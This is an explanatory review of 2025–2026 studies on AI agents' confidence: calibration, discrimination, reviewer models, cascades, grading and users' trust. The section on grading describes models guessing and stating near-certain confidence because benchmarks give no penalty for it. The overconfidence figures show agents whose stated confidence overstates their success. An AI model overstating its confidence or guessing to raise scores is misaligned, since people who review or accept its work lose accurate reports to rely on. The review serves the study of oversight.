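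All nine average predictions were too high, by 20 to 77 percentage points. Seeing the finished code didn't seem to help, since AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the model from the task's difficulty. However, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the study establishes overconfidence but can't show which prediction discriminates best. Halving the intervals would require about four times as many tasks.

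Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. A quarter of the way through, Claude's average predicted chance of success was 58%. By three quarters, it had fallen to 17%, below the actual success rate, and the drop was slightly larger on successful attempts. An operator who stopped agents when their confidence fell would have stopped many attempts that were going to succeed.

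Platt scaling cut the ECE of the predictions GPT-5.2-Codex made after doing the work from 0.42 to 0.01. That figure is probably too low, because Kaddour and colleagues describe no separate test set for it. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated score an ECE of about 0.04 or more. The correction leaves AUROC at 0.58, so most of the corrected predictions are probably close to the overall success rate of 35%. Under the law firm's rule, a person would then review all the code, which is the right decision but could have been made from the success rate alone.

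The bug-finding prompt gave the lowest ECE for every model among uncorrected predictions made before or after the work, at about twice the cost of an ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so subtracting a constant would have worked as well. For the other two models, it lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. A search that found real faults would be expected to produce this pattern, but neither difference is statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding review found that another part of the program would leave out the new information and gave the change 25%, and it failed.

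### Newer agents

Studies of later models also find overconfidence, but discrimination varies much more. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on questions that require long web searches. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis.

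| Work | Mean confidence | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, GPT-5.2-Codex, after the work | 73% | 35% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Web research, five open models, at the end | 65% | 31% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Open conjectures, before the work | 62% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The conjectures show that a badly calibrated score can still be useful. The model solved 9 of 87, including 4 of the 17 to which it had given a probability of at least 0.75. A random choice of 17 would include fewer than two of the solved ones on average. But with only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain, and a standard approximation puts its 95% interval at about 0.52 to 0.91. The model had also chosen the problems itself, keeping only those it gave at least a 50% chance. That favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated, so it might be less overconfident on problems that someone else chose.

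In web research, confidence became informative only at the end. Halfway through, no measure that Li and colleagues tried had an average AUROC above 0.60. They attribute this to agents switching lines of search, which makes their confidence in the earlier line irrelevant. On command-line programming tasks, three of the same models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. Kaddour and colleagues found halfway AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.64 with different programming tasks and models, so a developer can't assume that a result for "coding" applies to every coding product.

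A single model's confidence can be more reliable on some types of code than on others. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that a small coding model's recalibrated token probabilities had an ECE of about 0.05 or less on Bash, SQL and Python, but an AUROC of 0.70 on SQL and only 0.51 on the other two. A developer who looked only at ECE would have thought the probabilities could be relied on for all three.

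Training can improve a model's confidence scores. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) reduced a small agent's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12, although the agent still had trouble telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

### Accepting work without review

Li and colleagues' results show that even with an AUROC of 0.85, a model's most confident answers can be wrong too often to accept without review. On average, 62% of attempts at web research failed. Flagging every final answer with a confidence below 0.9 caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged answers were failures. These averages imply that about 32% of the unflagged answers were wrong, even though each had a stated confidence of at least 90%. With the law firm's costs, accepting those answers would cost about three times as much as reviewing them.

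Low-confidence flags are still useful for deciding where to spend more effort. Li and colleagues made agents start again after a final answer with low confidence. This improved accuracy more than having agents stop to reflect midway, and took a similar number of steps.

The newest models can also be too confident in the answers they rate most likely to be right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, with an average of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. Those errors, about 21 in all, would cost the law firm as much as 210 reviews, so it would be cheaper to review all 123 answers.

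Asking another model to do the review may not help much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports how often recent models accepted wrong work and rejected correct work. The last column shows what these rates would mean if 30% of the work were wrong before the review.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Errors left in accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
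| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 29% |

GPT-6 Astra looks much stricter, but it rejected correct work almost as often as wrong work, so its approval says very little.

Accepting work safely therefore requires people to grade a random sample of the answers above the threshold, as for a certificate. Even then, accepting all of those answers can cause a loss when the average error rate is within the limit. Suppose half the accepted answers are right 99% of the time and the other half 82%. The overall error rate is 9.5%, which meets a 10% limit, but errors in the second half cost the law firm 1.8 times as much as reviewing those answers would, so it should review that half.

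### Asking about effort or ability

A model can report more than its probability of success. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, effort, ability at the task, and how pleasant the task was. Some were standard tasks from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and the others were hard tasks from benchmarks that current models struggle with.

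Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did, and higher effort ratings meant a lower chance of success. For each model, the table shows how much higher AUROC was with the best single rating than with confidence.

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 10.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Open | 8.4 points | 8.9 points |

These gains are somewhat inflated, because the best of seven ratings, chosen after seeing the results, can never do worse than confidence. But which rating was best was rarely arbitrary. Effort worked best on most tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence were more often best on tasks that need recall. This makes sense, since a model can recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one. Errors were also easier to predict on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks, even with the best rating for each.

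A developer needs labelled examples to convert an effort rating of 7 into a probability, and that conversion has the same limits as any other fitted correction.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also let models decline hard questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. Among the questions it answered when it could decline, it got 35.2% right if it first considered its confidence, 39.4% if it considered effort, and 41.5% if it considered confidence, effort and ability. Even in the best case, most of its answers were still wrong. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved by less than one percentage point in every version, although its ratings carried information about its errors. A model can give useful ratings without using them to decide when to decline, so it may be better for the surrounding software to apply the threshold.

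### Can confidence decide which model answers?

Companies can save money by giving easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, an arrangement called a cascade. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, argue that calibrated confidence is reliable enough for this. Their method has four steps:

1. Recalibrate both models on labelled examples.
2. Sort the examples into bins by the small model's confidence.
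3. In each bin, subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's.
4. Let the small model keep new questions that fall in the bins with the smallest differences, and send the rest to the large model.

For example, if the averages are 0.95 and 0.97 in one bin and 0.55 and 0.75 in another, the small model answers the questions in the first bin. Hao and colleagues used versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On five sets of language tasks, the cascade was more accurate than random assignment when both sent the same share of questions to the large model.

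Recalibration cut the small model's ECE from 0.183 to 0.090 on the half of the MMLU questions that Hao and colleagues had not used for fitting, so this is evidence only about new questions from the same distribution. They also tested image models on corrupted pictures, using a measure on which random assignment scores 0.5 and higher is better. The cascade scored 0.80 on ordinary pictures and between 0.54 and 0.64 on the most corrupted ones, which is still better than random assignment, though only slightly so on foggy pictures.

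Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), by contrast, argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a language model's stated confidence is just more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. They say any calibration has to come from outside the model, for instance from a correction fitted on labelled data. They focus on an insurer's or a hospital's own records, whose distribution differs from that of the text a language model learned from. They recommend models trained directly on such records, and their company develops models of this kind. They report no experiment on confidence.

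The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hao and colleagues use token probabilities, not stated confidence, and calibrate them from outside the model with labelled examples. Vandeventer and colleagues are right that nothing in ordinary text guarantees that stated confidence matches accuracy. But stated confidence can still be very informative, as the AUROC of 0.85 in web research shows, and training can reward its accuracy directly. Vandeventer and colleagues want models to give prediction sets with guaranteed coverage instead, but that guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration data.

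Cascades also depend less on accurate confidence than unreviewed work does. If a cascade picks the wrong model, it loses some accuracy or wastes computing time, but it never does much worse than the small model alone. That confidence works for routing is therefore weak evidence that people can stop checking the answers.

### Why grading can reward guessing

Models may be overconfident partly because of how developers grade them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give an answer either full marks or none, so guessing never scores worse than answering "I don't know".

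Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know, and about 70 if it guesses. A developer who picks the higher-scoring version will pick the one that guesses. The grade also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model loses no points by claiming to be 99% sure of a guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability of being right, answering has a positive expected score only if

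p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Compared with a right answer, a wrong one scores 10 points less and declining scores 1 point less, which matches the law firm's decision. In the example, guessing on the 40 unknown questions would now lower the score from 60 to about −200.

This argument explains why developers have little reason to prefer cautious models, but it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence comes from grading.

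### What users think the model knows

Even a reliable confidence score doesn't help users who never see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants didn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

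| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People's confidence was also much less well calibrated than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of that gap may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread them across levels of model confidence, which probably made wrong answers more common than in ordinary use. The models are also old, and current ones may explain their answers differently.

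In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved.

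However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not get more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Better wording helped them see which of the model's answers to doubt, but they needed to know the subject to correct them.
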